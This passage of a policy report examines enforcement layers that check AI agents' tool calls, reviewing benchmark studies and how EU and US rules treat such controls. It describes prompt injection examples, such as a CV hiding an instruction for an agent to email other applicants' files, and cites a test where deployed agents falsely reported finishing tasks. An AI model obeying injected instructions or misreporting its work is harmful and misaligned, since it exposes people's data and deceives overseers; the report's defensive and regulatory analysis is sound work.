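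All of these measurements assume that somebody's policy or rule list is correct, so none can reveal a rule missing from it, such as a limit on refunds per customer in the retailer's case. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise warns that a rule set that always gives the same answer for the same input may still be incomplete.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted actions

A rule that examines one call at a time cannot detect harm that depends on earlier calls. Suppose the retailer's agent sends a customer a marketing email. If the retailer relies on consent, the email is lawful only if the customer opted in beforehand, but the call looks the same either way. Individually harmless calls can also combine into harmful sequences, which happened more than 90 per cent of the time in experiments cited in *Mind the GAP* (2026).

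*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) measured how much a layer gains from checking the whole path. Its monitor, C-Trace, records each message and tool call in a conversation and labels it with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. C-Trace then checks this record against four rules drawn from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One rule requires consent before marketing. Consent can be recorded only through the company's own opt-in mechanism, so a message claiming "I already consented yesterday" does not count. Another rule forbids the agent to disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion.

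The researchers ran 400 attack dialogues against each of four agents, which worked in retail, air travel, health care and banking. All four used GPT-4o mini with instructions never to refuse, so that the model's own caution would not inflate the monitor's results. With no monitor, every attempt to get the retail agent to send a marketing email without consent succeeded. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, which examines each message separately, let 98 per cent of these attempts through. C-Trace stopped all of them, blocked none of 400 legitimate dialogues across the four agents, and typically added about two millionths of a second per event.

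C-Trace's perfect score depends on perfect data labels. When Kahani and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of the labels at random, C-Trace missed up to 12 per cent of some kinds of violation, and when they deleted half, it missed up to 60 per cent. When they added false labels at a 10 per cent rate, it blocked up to 16 per cent of legitimate dialogues. A company that wants credit for path checks should therefore measure its labelling errors as well as test its rules.

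Checking the path also helps only against sequences that somebody thought to forbid. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that current defences reduce individual failures but do not prevent an agent from doing harm within its permissions. The survey concludes that practical, general-purpose defences remain "largely elusive". C-Trace is a partial exception, since it stops some harmful uses of permitted tools, but only those its four rules cover. In 8 of 288 runs of the NOMOS banking test, the attacker's instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the account's history, a payment that the policy permitted and the layer did not block.

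### From benchmarks to real deployments

Six of these evaluations are detailed enough to compare with the four ways harm can occur despite a layer. None measured unchecked actions, because each test routed the relevant actions through the layer by design. The table shows what they measured about the other three ways.

| Evaluation | Wrong decisions | Wrong rules | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
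| Zhang and colleagues (ActGov) | Successful attacks, whatever the cause | Rules too strict for unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Yu and colleagues (NOMOS) | Remaining violations, whatever the cause | Defective drafts | Payments to known recipients, unless a careful bank would have forbidden them |
| *Think Before You Act* (JevAct) | Only through completed tasks | Incorrect calls that no question covered | No |
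| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues (VeriWeave) | Approvals of harmful actions | Needless referrals | No |
| Kholkar and Ahuja (Policy-as-Prompt) | Accuracy of the judge | Rules that the models failed to extract | No |
| Kahani and colleagues (C-Trace) | Effect of labelling errors | No | No |

None of the six measured harm in a real deployment either. Kholkar and Ahuja came closest. They used documents from real internal projects, and the company deployed the resulting policies after small changes, but their results come from prepared test cases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say their work still needs naturally occurring cases from real deployments.

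Benchmark results can change for reasons unrelated to safety. With GPT-4.1 playing the customer, JevAct raised the share of telecom support tasks that agents solved in all three runs by an average of 17 percentage points. The improvement disappeared when another model played the customer. Attackers can also get around enforcement layers, and a score on a fixed set of cases does not reflect this.

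*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns of a possible error in the other direction, because the literature reflects what researchers publish and may overstate the gaps in companies' defences. The products that Kim and colleagues examined offer little evidence that it does. Six open-source agents had mostly partial defences, and the web agents among them kept logs that no automated system searched for suspicious behaviour.

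Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend a "shadow mode" in which the layer judges real actions without blocking any, while reviewers compare its decisions with existing practice. A month of this, together with an independent review of a sample of allowed refunds, would give the retailer a field estimate of both misses and false blocks. Insurers' loss records could eventually help check such estimates.

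### What a company could claim before a regulator

If the retailer offered its layer as evidence of reasonable care, it could credibly claim that a fixed rule using reliable records will stop a defined violation, such as a second refund of one order. The published tests support the mechanism, and a replay of the retailer's own logs would show whether its version works. It could make a similar claim for rules that depend on earlier events if it also reported how often its labels are wrong. It could also say that layers of this type stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in tests where the tasks resembled those used to write the rules.

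A regulator should not accept a miss rate copied from a paper or a vendor's brochure, given how badly Yang's rules did on unfamiliar cases. A claim of zero harmful actions means little unless the company also states how many harmful actions the layer faced and how much legitimate work it stopped. The studies don't show that a layer reduces financial losses by any particular percentage, or that it will hold up against fraudsters who study it. They also don't justify removing the clerk who reviews large refunds, because none of them compared a layer with human reviewers doing their normal work.

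## What the EU AI Act gives credit for

The EU AI Act reserves its main safety duties for high-risk systems, and a system's use mostly determines whether it is high-risk. The retailer's refund agent normally isn't. Nannini and colleagues classify this kind of agent as subject to the Act's transparency rules, which require telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. It becomes high-risk only if it also takes part in decisions such as those about credit or insurance. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, even if it runs on the same model and calls its tools in the same way.

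A layer that stops wrongful refunds may therefore save the retailer money, but the retailer has no high-risk duty for the layer to help it meet. A recruitment agent is a better test. Suppose an employer rents one from a software firm to read CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and write rejection emails. The firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An enforcement layer holds back every rejection until a recruiter approves it.

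Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so nobody has to meet them yet. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Official Journal published the changes on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current articles with the changes marked.

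The Act has no article on agents or on enforcement layers. The European Commission's online answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on the subject as "only preliminary". Companies have to work out from the general rules how the Act treats an enforcement layer.

### Can a layer change the category?

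The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make an agent's intended purpose decisive, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The software firm therefore could not avoid high-risk status by arguing that its agent decides nothing because a recruiter approves each rejection. Under the draft, human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. This makes sense because if an approval step took the agent out of the category, the firm would no longer have to tell the recruiter how accurate the rankings are, and the approval would soon mean very little.

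Article 6(3) offers a narrower route out of the high-risk category. A system for an Annex III use is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work for an assessment. If a layer's rules restricted the recruitment agent to sorting applications by vacancy and flagging incomplete forms, the firm could call this a narrow procedural task, since the European Commission gives similar examples for school admissions and visa files. But the agent would leave the high-risk category because it does less, and the layer would only be evidence of that limit.

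An agent that ranks candidates can't use this exemption, because Article 6(3) excludes systems that profile people, and scoring a CV for likely performance at work is profiling. The draft also requires a system to meet one of the four conditions, and a firm can't argue separately that its system is low-risk. Even a layer with a measured miss rate of zero would therefore not help the firm qualify.

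Splitting the agent into separate modules for reading CVs, scoring them and writing emails would not help either. The European Commission assesses linked components as a whole where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and it names agentic systems as an example. The draft is unclear about whether part of an agent can still be exempt. One passage keeps the exemption open for functions that are genuinely separable from a high-risk system, but another rules it out for any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second passage would make a form-checking tool for job applications high-risk merely because it belongs to an agent. The first passage fits the Act better, because the exemption in Article 6(3) depends on what a system does, regardless of its architecture.

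Controls can affect the categories more slowly through Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III or remove them. In deciding, the Commission must consider how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Good field data on enforcement layers could therefore influence a decision about a whole class of uses, though not the classification of one company's agent.

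### Excluding high-risk uses by contract or by code

A firm that sells a general-purpose agent may find that customers use it for recruitment without asking. The European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the firm's examples or marketing promote that use. All its materials must describe the limits clearly and consistently.

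Nannini and colleagues recommend that the firm exclude employment, credit and health care uses in its contract and enforce the exclusion in the interface through which the agent calls its tools. They warn that a generic disclaimer is insufficient if customers could set up a high-risk use with trivial effort. The draft guidelines do not discuss technical blocks, but their reference to feasibility gives blocks some weight, since a block makes the use less feasible and supports what the firm writes in its documentation. A block alone can't settle the system's intended purpose, because Article 3(12) defines that purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A firm that advertises CV screening has therefore declared that purpose even if its software blocks some attempts.

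How well a block works also depends on the use. A layer can block the agent's access to an applicant database and to the tool that sends rejections. But an employer can paste 200 CVs into a chat and ask for a ranking, which needs no tool call, so the layer would have nothing to check. To block that, the firm would also need a classifier that reads conversations, which would miss some rankings and stop some harmless requests, such as a jobseeker asking for help shortening her own CV. Regulators should therefore give technical blocking more weight for uses that need a particular tool than for uses that need only text.

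An employer that got around the block would probably become the provider itself under Article 25's rule on changes of purpose. The original firm would then not have to hand over its documentation to the employer if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, whether or not it had also built a block.

These readings could still change. The draft appeared on 19 May 2026, and the Commission invited comments until 23 June. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable for adoption, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The national authorities that enforce the Act will probably still follow the guidelines, and they can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid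 the high-risk duties.

### Design first, then control

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. An enforcement layer can count as evidence in this assessment, but the strength of that evidence varies by requirement.

Article 9 requires a risk management process, and its fifth paragraph puts the measures in order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

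In the recruitment case, the firm could remove the agent's email tool and have it save rejections as drafts for a recruiter to send. That would eliminate the risk of an unreviewed rejection going out through the tool. A layer that holds the emails back is a control measure, and the firm would have to explain why it chose that over the simpler design. It may have a good reason, such as needing the agent to send thousands of routine acknowledgements as well. The firm could also argue that a layer built into the product is part of the design, and the wording allows that reading. Under either reading, the firm cannot use a layer to justify keeping a hazard that a simple change to the agent would have removed.

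The Act's reference to each hazard fits process engineers' rule of crediting a safeguard separately for each accident scenario. The layer may prevent almost all unreviewed rejections but do nothing about a ranking that disadvantages older applicants, because no single tool call in that process looks wrong. To address the ranking hazard, the firm needs suitable training data, which Article 10 covers, and tests of the rankings.

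Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. A firm that relies on a layer could set one threshold for the layer's miss rate and another for the share of legitimate actions it blocks. The Act doesn't specify values for these thresholds, so a firm could choose lenient ones, and a regulator should ask how it chose them.

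### What the layer's log covers

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help the provider and deployer monitor the system, spot risks and identify substantial modifications (unplanned changes that affect its compliance or purpose). An enforcement layer's log of tool calls and decisions meets part of this requirement.

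Such a log is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that they had completed a task while the state of the system contradicted them. But the layer records only what passes through it, so it logs the rejection email and may have no trace of the ranking behind it. Nannini and colleagues want logs detailed enough to reconstruct the whole chain, including the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved, its reasoning and the outcome, without storing more personal data than necessary. The firm therefore also needs records from inside the agent and from the outside systems.

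Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the layer runs on a vendor's servers, the logs may be outside both companies' control, so the contract with the vendor should secure access to them.

Agents with a long-term memory pose a further difficulty because their behaviour can drift. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider who cannot trace the drift cannot show that the system is still the one it assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, so for recruitment agents this describes the position from December 2027. Their remedy includes saving versions of the agent's tool list, memory and policy settings at regular intervals. A layer can supply its rule set for these snapshots and stop the agent from using a tool that the provider never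 assessed, but it won't detect a gradual change in the kind of candidate the agent favours.

### Attacks, and the case for limits outside the model

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An enforcement layer does not make the ranking of candidates more accurate, but it can contribute to robustness, for which the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans. For example, the layer could hold all rejections when it cannot reach its approval records.

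An external enforcement layer contributes mainly to cybersecurity. Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. A job applicant might do this by hiding an instruction in a CV for the agent to email him the other applicants' files.

Nannini and colleagues argue from this requirement (which they cite as Article 15(4)) that a limit on an agent must sit in the interface between the model and its tools, where the model cannot change it. An attacker's text can override a prompt, so a limit that exists only in the prompt is open to the kind of attack the system must withstand. For example, an agent that summarises emails should receive a function for reading them but none for sending or deleting them. They also call for three measures that an enforcement layer can provide: separate permissions for each type of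 action, tighter privileges when the input comes from an untrusted source, and logs that distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

The claim that a "resilient" system needs controls outside the model is open to challenge. The Act does not prescribe an architecture, and it asks for solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider could try to show that its model resists hidden instructions well enough, since most attacks in Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests failed even without a defence. But even a low success rate is a problem for a public job advertisement, because hundreds of strangers can submit text and a persistent one can apply again. Narrowing the agent's access usually costs much less than a leak of applicants' files. The argument for outside controls is convincing for actions with serious consequences, but a prompt may well be appropriate for trivial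 ones, such as setting the tone of an email.

The Act supports enforcement layers less than their vendors might hope. The clearest way to apply it is to remove a capability altogether, which needs no layer. An agent can also follow a hidden instruction to "rank this candidate first" without using a forbidden tool, so a narrow interface or an enforcement layer might not stop it. And if Nannini and colleagues are right, external limits are part of the minimum required for a high-risk agent, so having them gives a regulator no reason to relax other requirements.

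### Permission and authority

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under its third paragraph, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The software firm could build the approval step for rejections into the agent, or instruct the employer to add it in the employer's own layer. If the employer adds a layer that the firm never mentioned, it may be a sensible precaution, but the firm can't present it as one of its oversight measures in the conformity assessment.

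A rule that automatically blocks an action involves no person, so it isn't human oversight by itself. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust its output too much, interpret that output, override it and stop the system. An enforcement layer helps mainly with the last two, for example by pausing the agent. A recruiter would still need to learn what a score of 71 means and for which jobs the scores are unreliable. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it. A layer cannot replace either person, however accurate it is. The Act makes some exceptions to the two-person requirement for police and border authorities.

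Nannini and colleagues have a second reason for wanting controls outside the model. Training texts contain many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training may have rewarded a model for doing the same, so instructing it to cooperate with supervisors guarantees little. But they don't consider an external block sufficient either. They distinguish permission, which concerns whether an action may go ahead at all, from authority, which concerns whether the right person has made an informed judgment about it first.

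The employer's layer might permit anyone with a recruiter's login to approve a rejection. But if a candidate with an unusual career scores just below the cut-off, the person with authority to decide may be the hiring manager, who would need to see the CV and the reasons for the low score. Nannini and colleagues want the layer to choose the level of oversight for each action, based on the type of action and live information such as the model's confidence. They also want it to record whom it notified, what that person decided and why. An approval logged two seconds after the request appeared would suggest that nobody had assessed the case. To limit delays, they propose suspending only the steps that depend on the held action, so interview invitations could still go out while a rejection awaits approval.

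They think no existing enforcement infrastructure does all this. Their standard is stricter than Article 14, which requires oversight to match the risks, level of autonomy and context, but does not clearly require a new calculation for every action. They also accept that prior approval is not always mandatory. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, because a company could have perfect records of who had permission but no evidence that anyone had considered any of the candidates.

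### What the employer still has to do

An enforcement layer best suits the first of the deployer's duties in Article 26, under which deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions forbid unreviewed rejections, the employer can produce its rule set and logs to show that it enforced the ban. It may also choose how to organise the oversight measures the provider has specified, so it may use a layer from another supplier.

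The layer can also help with monitoring. A sudden rise in blocked emails, for example, may show that something has gone wrong. If the employer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Software can carry out the suspension, but someone has to recognise the risk and report it. Even with a layer, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

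Legislators wrote into the Act the cases where one safeguard can stand in for another. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. European technical standards can give a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites them. Under the amended Article 2, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product-safety laws that protect people at least as well can limit some of the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's text contains no such clause for a control that a company installs. A company can therefore offer a layer as a way of meeting a duty, but cannot ask a regulator to waive the duty because the layer exists. This is reasonable, given how little is known about how layers compare with human reviewers.

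### When a deployer becomes a provider

Companies that add or adjust a layer may worry about Article 25, under which a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer would then need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation and quality management system. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would normally have to cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

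A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The table applies these conditions to five things the employer might do. The answers are provisional because the European Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

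| What the employer does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Adds a layer to enforce the provider's instructions | Remains a deployer |
| Moves an approval threshold within a range that the provider assessed | Remains a deployer |
| Adds a rule that stops the agent from opening applications in foreign languages | May become a provider, because the rule could lead to discrimination |
| Switches off an approval step on which the provider's assessment relied | Probably becomes a provider |
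| Sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants | Becomes a provider, because the purpose has changed |

The first answer is not obvious, because the Act's definition of substantial modification covers changes that affect compliance without saying that the effect must be negative. Read literally, it could give an employer that made the agent safer all the duties of a provider. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, suggests otherwise. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change is substantial only if it alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. A layer that only lowers risk would not meet these conditions. The Blue Guide does not settle the question,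 since the AI Act has its own definition, but its approach is better because the literal reading would give deployers a reason to leave known dangers alone.

A similar problem arises for older systems. The Act's duties generally don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. If adding a layer counted as such a change, a company might decide not to add one.

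Extra restrictions can, however, do harm. The rule on foreign languages in the table shuts out applicants even though it only blocks actions. Before introducing a restriction, an employer should test it on past applications to see how it affects people.

The provider can remove much of the uncertainty through the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to list any changes that the provider determined in advance, at the initial conformity assessment. The software firm could state that employers may connect their own layer and raise the score below which a person must review a candidate, but may not switch off the approval step. An employer that stays within those limits makes only changes that the provider foresaw.

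The retailer has much more freedom because its refund agent is not high-risk. It can rewrite the refund rules before every sale without triggering Article 25. But if it let a rented agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be evaluating people's creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use, and the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The agent would probably need a new tool and a rule permitting it, so a legal check on changes to the rule set could catch the new use before it began.

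### What the supplier of a layer owes

If the software firm builds another company's layer into its recruitment agent, Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply with the Act. The article does not list specific contents for the agreement. A sensible agreement for a layer would cover known ways to bypass it, test results with the number of harmful actions tested, access to logs, and notice of updates that could change its decisions. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

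The rule exempts suppliers that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A firm that integrates a commercial layer, such as the one from AWS, therefore has a right to the supplier's help under this paragraph, but a firm that integrates Microsoft's open-source toolkit does not. The exemption spares volunteers a burden, but it also covers Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies. The firm's own duties are the same either way, so a firm that uses an open-source layer must find the failure modes itself or rely on what the developers publish.

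Article 25(4) also leaves a gap when the employer buys the layer. It governs the relationship between suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system, but the employer is only a deployer, so it has to negotiate for the same information itself.

### When the layer is a safety component

An enforcement layer could itself be a high-risk system in some settings, because the Act classifies certain safety components as high-risk. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission excludes purely financial loss from the second condition, so the retailer's layer is not a safety component. The draft's examples of safety functions include preventing a machine from starting when something is abnormal and supervising another system that performs a safety function.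 A layer that checks an agent's commands to a factory robot could do either.

Two further conditions narrow the group. The layer must itself be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Nannini and colleagues place deterministic, rule-based automation outside that definition, so a layer of fixed rules would not be high-risk on its own, but one that uses a learned classifier could be. For products under Annex I, the law must also require an outside body to assess the product, or equivalent scrutiny. The Omnibus moved machinery, including the robot, to a different part of Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products listed there, so the detailed duties for the robot's layer would come from machinery law.

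Annex III has separate rules for critical infrastructure. Suppose an agent adjusts the pressure in a gas network, and a layer with a learned model blocks commands that could rupture a pipe. The layer would probably be a high-risk safety component if the member state has designated the network's operator as a critical entity. But the European Commission excludes components that serve only cybersecurity or only prevent damage caused by third parties. A layer that exists only to stop hackers from misusing the agent would therefore fall outside the category, even if it prevented the same rupture.

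For critical infrastructure, the draft also makes an exception to the principle that safeguards do not change a system's category. Under the draft, companies and authorities judging whether an AI system is a safety component should consider whether a redundant or backup system protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A mechanical relief valve might therefore help keep the gas agent out of the high-risk category, and an operator could try to argue that an enforcement layer does the same. The passage sets no standard for how reliable or independent the backup must be. If the layer takes its pressure reading from the same faulty sensor as the agent, both will accept the same dangerous command. Before adopting the guidelines, the Commission should require evidence that the backup would still work when the AI system fails.

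## How finance, health, data protection and government security rules treat such controls

The retailer's refund agent is not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it handles customers' names and addresses, so data protection law applies in full. A bank, broker or hospital with a similar agent also answers to a sector regulator. Most sector rules are older than AI agents, and they usually treat an enforcement layer as evidence that a company has met a general duty. A few require some form of control as a minimum, so a company gets no credit for having it.

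### Access limits for banks in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on information technology risk in finance, has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Article 9 requires a bank to limit access to its systems "to what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only". If the bank has a complaints agent that can reimburse card fees, an enforcement layer can apply that limit to the agent. A credential with narrow permissions can too, and DORA does not give either priority. The layer is therefore evidence that the bank has met the required minimum, which is the limit itself.

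The same article requires a bank to record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems before they take effect, and to verify them afterwards. Raising the agent's reimbursement limit from 50 to 500 euros is such a change, even if a manager makes it in a few seconds on the vendor's dashboard. Process engineers give ordinary control systems little credit partly because staff can alter the software without re-evaluating it. That objection is weaker for a bank that follows DORA than for the retailer, because no comparable rule requires the retailer to retest its refund limits before a sale.

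### American banks and brokers

US bank supervisors have deliberately left agents out of their newest guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a bank suffers when it relies on a faulty or misused model. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. An enforcement layer therefore gets no credit under the new guidance, which sets no standard for agents to meet.

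Banks must still manage the risks of excluded systems. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, under which a bank's own risk practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for those systems. Binding safety and soundness standards also require banks to have internal controls suited to their size and the risk of their activities, and an enforcement layer can serve as evidence of such controls. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, even on models that it covers, but they will if they can connect insufficient risk management with unsafe practices or a violation of law. As of April, the agencies also planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including agents.

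If a bank's enforcement layer uses a conventional statistical fraud score to decide which reimbursements to escalate, the guidance probably covers the score but, oddly, not the agent whose actions the score helps to check.

Brokers have more specific advice. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. In December 2025, FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its annual oversight report, suggested that firms using agents consider how to monitor the agents' access, where to involve people, how to track actions, and how to set up "guardrails or control mechanisms". Unlike the rule, these suggestions are not binding. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and relieves firms of no existing ones, so it cannot be read as permission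 to replace a supervisor with software.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, has a stricter tone. A quarter of its member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists practices FINRA suggests, including narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The last suggestion matters most for enforcement layers. A broker could follow it by using a layer to block its agent from the payment system entirely, but a layer that allowed payments of up to 200 dollars would fall short, however accurate its checks were. FINRA's preference resembles the AI Act's, under which a provider should remove a hazard by design before adding controls.

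### Why a bank cannot outsource the duty along with the layer

Many companies will rent their enforcement layer from a vendor. Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial company that buys technology services from a vendor must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its obligations. The US banking agencies took the same position in their 2023 guidance on third parties, and in 2021 FINRA reminded brokers of their supervisory obligations when outsourcing to vendors.

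Keeping the duty with the bank is sensible because the vendor usually supplies the software that evaluates the rules, while the bank decides what the rules are. If the bank forgets to limit reimbursements per customer, the vendor's product still works as sold. Only the bank knows what its customers are entitled to, so only it can notice the missing limit. If the contract moved the duty to the vendor, banks would also have a reason to choose vendors by price and ask few questions. The bank may be able to recover money from a vendor whose product failed, but its supervisor will still hold the bank to the original duty.

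Under DORA, the bank must assess the vendor before signing, enter the contract in a register, and agree on matters such as access to its data and help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier for that function, which is relevant if the same cloud company runs both the agent and the layer. An outage would then disable both, which is dangerous only if payments go through unchecked instead of stopping when the layer is unreachable.

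In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities designated AWS and Microsoft, which both offer enforcement layers, among the technology providers critical to EU finance. The designation puts both companies under direct European oversight, but it doesn't certify their products or change the duties of banks that use them.

### Controls outside a medical device

Medical-device law has dealt for longer with how far a safeguard outside a product should count. For example, a manufacturer might sell software that sets the dose on hospital infusion pumps, while separate software blocks any dose above a limit for the patient's weight.

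The EU's Medical Device Regulation ranks safety measures in much the same order as the AI Act, with safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. It also requires the manufacturer to state the minimum hardware, network and security measures that its software needs to run as intended. The manufacturer can therefore rely on the dose limiter if it specifies the limiter, tests the combination and includes both in its risk analysis. As under the AI Act, a layer that the customer adds on its own initiative doesn't count towards the manufacturer's case. If a vendor markets a layer specifically for preventing pump overdoses, the layer may itself be a medical device.

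IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, goes further and lets external controls lower the software's safety class. It has three classes, and higher classes require more development work and documentation. Under the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer first assumes that the software is certain to fail, then considers risk controls outside that software, which may be hardware, an independent software system or a clinical procedure. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software goes into the lowest class.

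Under the first step, a manufacturer can't take its own estimate that the dosing software errs once in 10,000 doses, multiply it by the limiter's rate of missing one overdose in 100, and claim a risk of one in a million. It has to assume the dosing software has failed and assess what the limiter would do. Even then, the 1-in-100 figure holds only if the limiter's mistakes are independent of the dosing software's. If a nurse enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154, both programs will accept a dose 2.2 times too large.

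The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises this standard, but its 2023 guidance on software submissions takes the opposite approach to a similar question. The FDA recommends fuller documentation if a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury, and manufacturers should judge this before taking any risk controls into account. A manufacturer can cite the dose limiter in its submission as evidence that the product is safe, but the limiter can't reduce the amount of documentation the FDA expects.

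IEC 62304 is voluntary and the FDA's guidance is not binding, although since February 2026 the FDA's binding quality rules have incorporated an international standard that requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout production. The FDA's approach seems the better model for agents for now. A reviewer can judge whether an independent limiter deserves trust only by reading about the software it limits, and IEC 62304 calls for less of that documentation in the cases where the manufacturer relies on the limiter most. Having less documentation would matter little for a simple mechanical stop on a pump, because an engineer can test the stop separately.

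### Patient records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, predates today's AI agents but fits them well. Hospitals and health insurers must allow access to electronic patient records "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". An agent is a software program, so a hospital that lets its appointment agent use a doctor's login with full access to every record has a compliance problem even if the agent never misuses that access. The rule also requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data.

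The rule therefore requires access control and activity records as a minimum, but it does not require a particular component to supply them. The records system could restrict the agent to appointment times. An enforcement layer is more useful when permission depends on context, such as when the agent may open a patient's contact details only while that patient is on the telephone. The hospital could offer the layer's rules and logs as evidence.

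HIPAA has also allowed limited substitution. Some measures in its Security Rule are "addressable", so an organisation may adopt an equivalent alternative if it documents why the original measure is unreasonable in its case. One such measure is automatic logoff after a period of inactivity. An agent has no workstation to leave unattended, so a hospital could argue that a layer which withdraws the agent's credential after each task achieves the same purpose. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making almost all of these measures mandatory, which would leave much less room for such arguments.

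If the layer's vendor receives patient data on the hospital's behalf, the vendor becomes a "business associate" with its own security duties, and the hospital needs a contract with it. The hospital remains responsible as well. A layer that copies whole tool calls to an outside server also creates a new place from which patient data can leak.

### Spain's rule against a dangerous combination

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures and to be able to demonstrate compliance. The regulation does not mention agents, but a layer that restricts an agent's access to customer records is one such measure, and its logs help demonstrate compliance. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that an organisation that deploys an agent stays accountable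 for it. A retailer therefore could not answer a complaint about leaked addresses by saying that the agent, or the vendor's layer, had made the decision.

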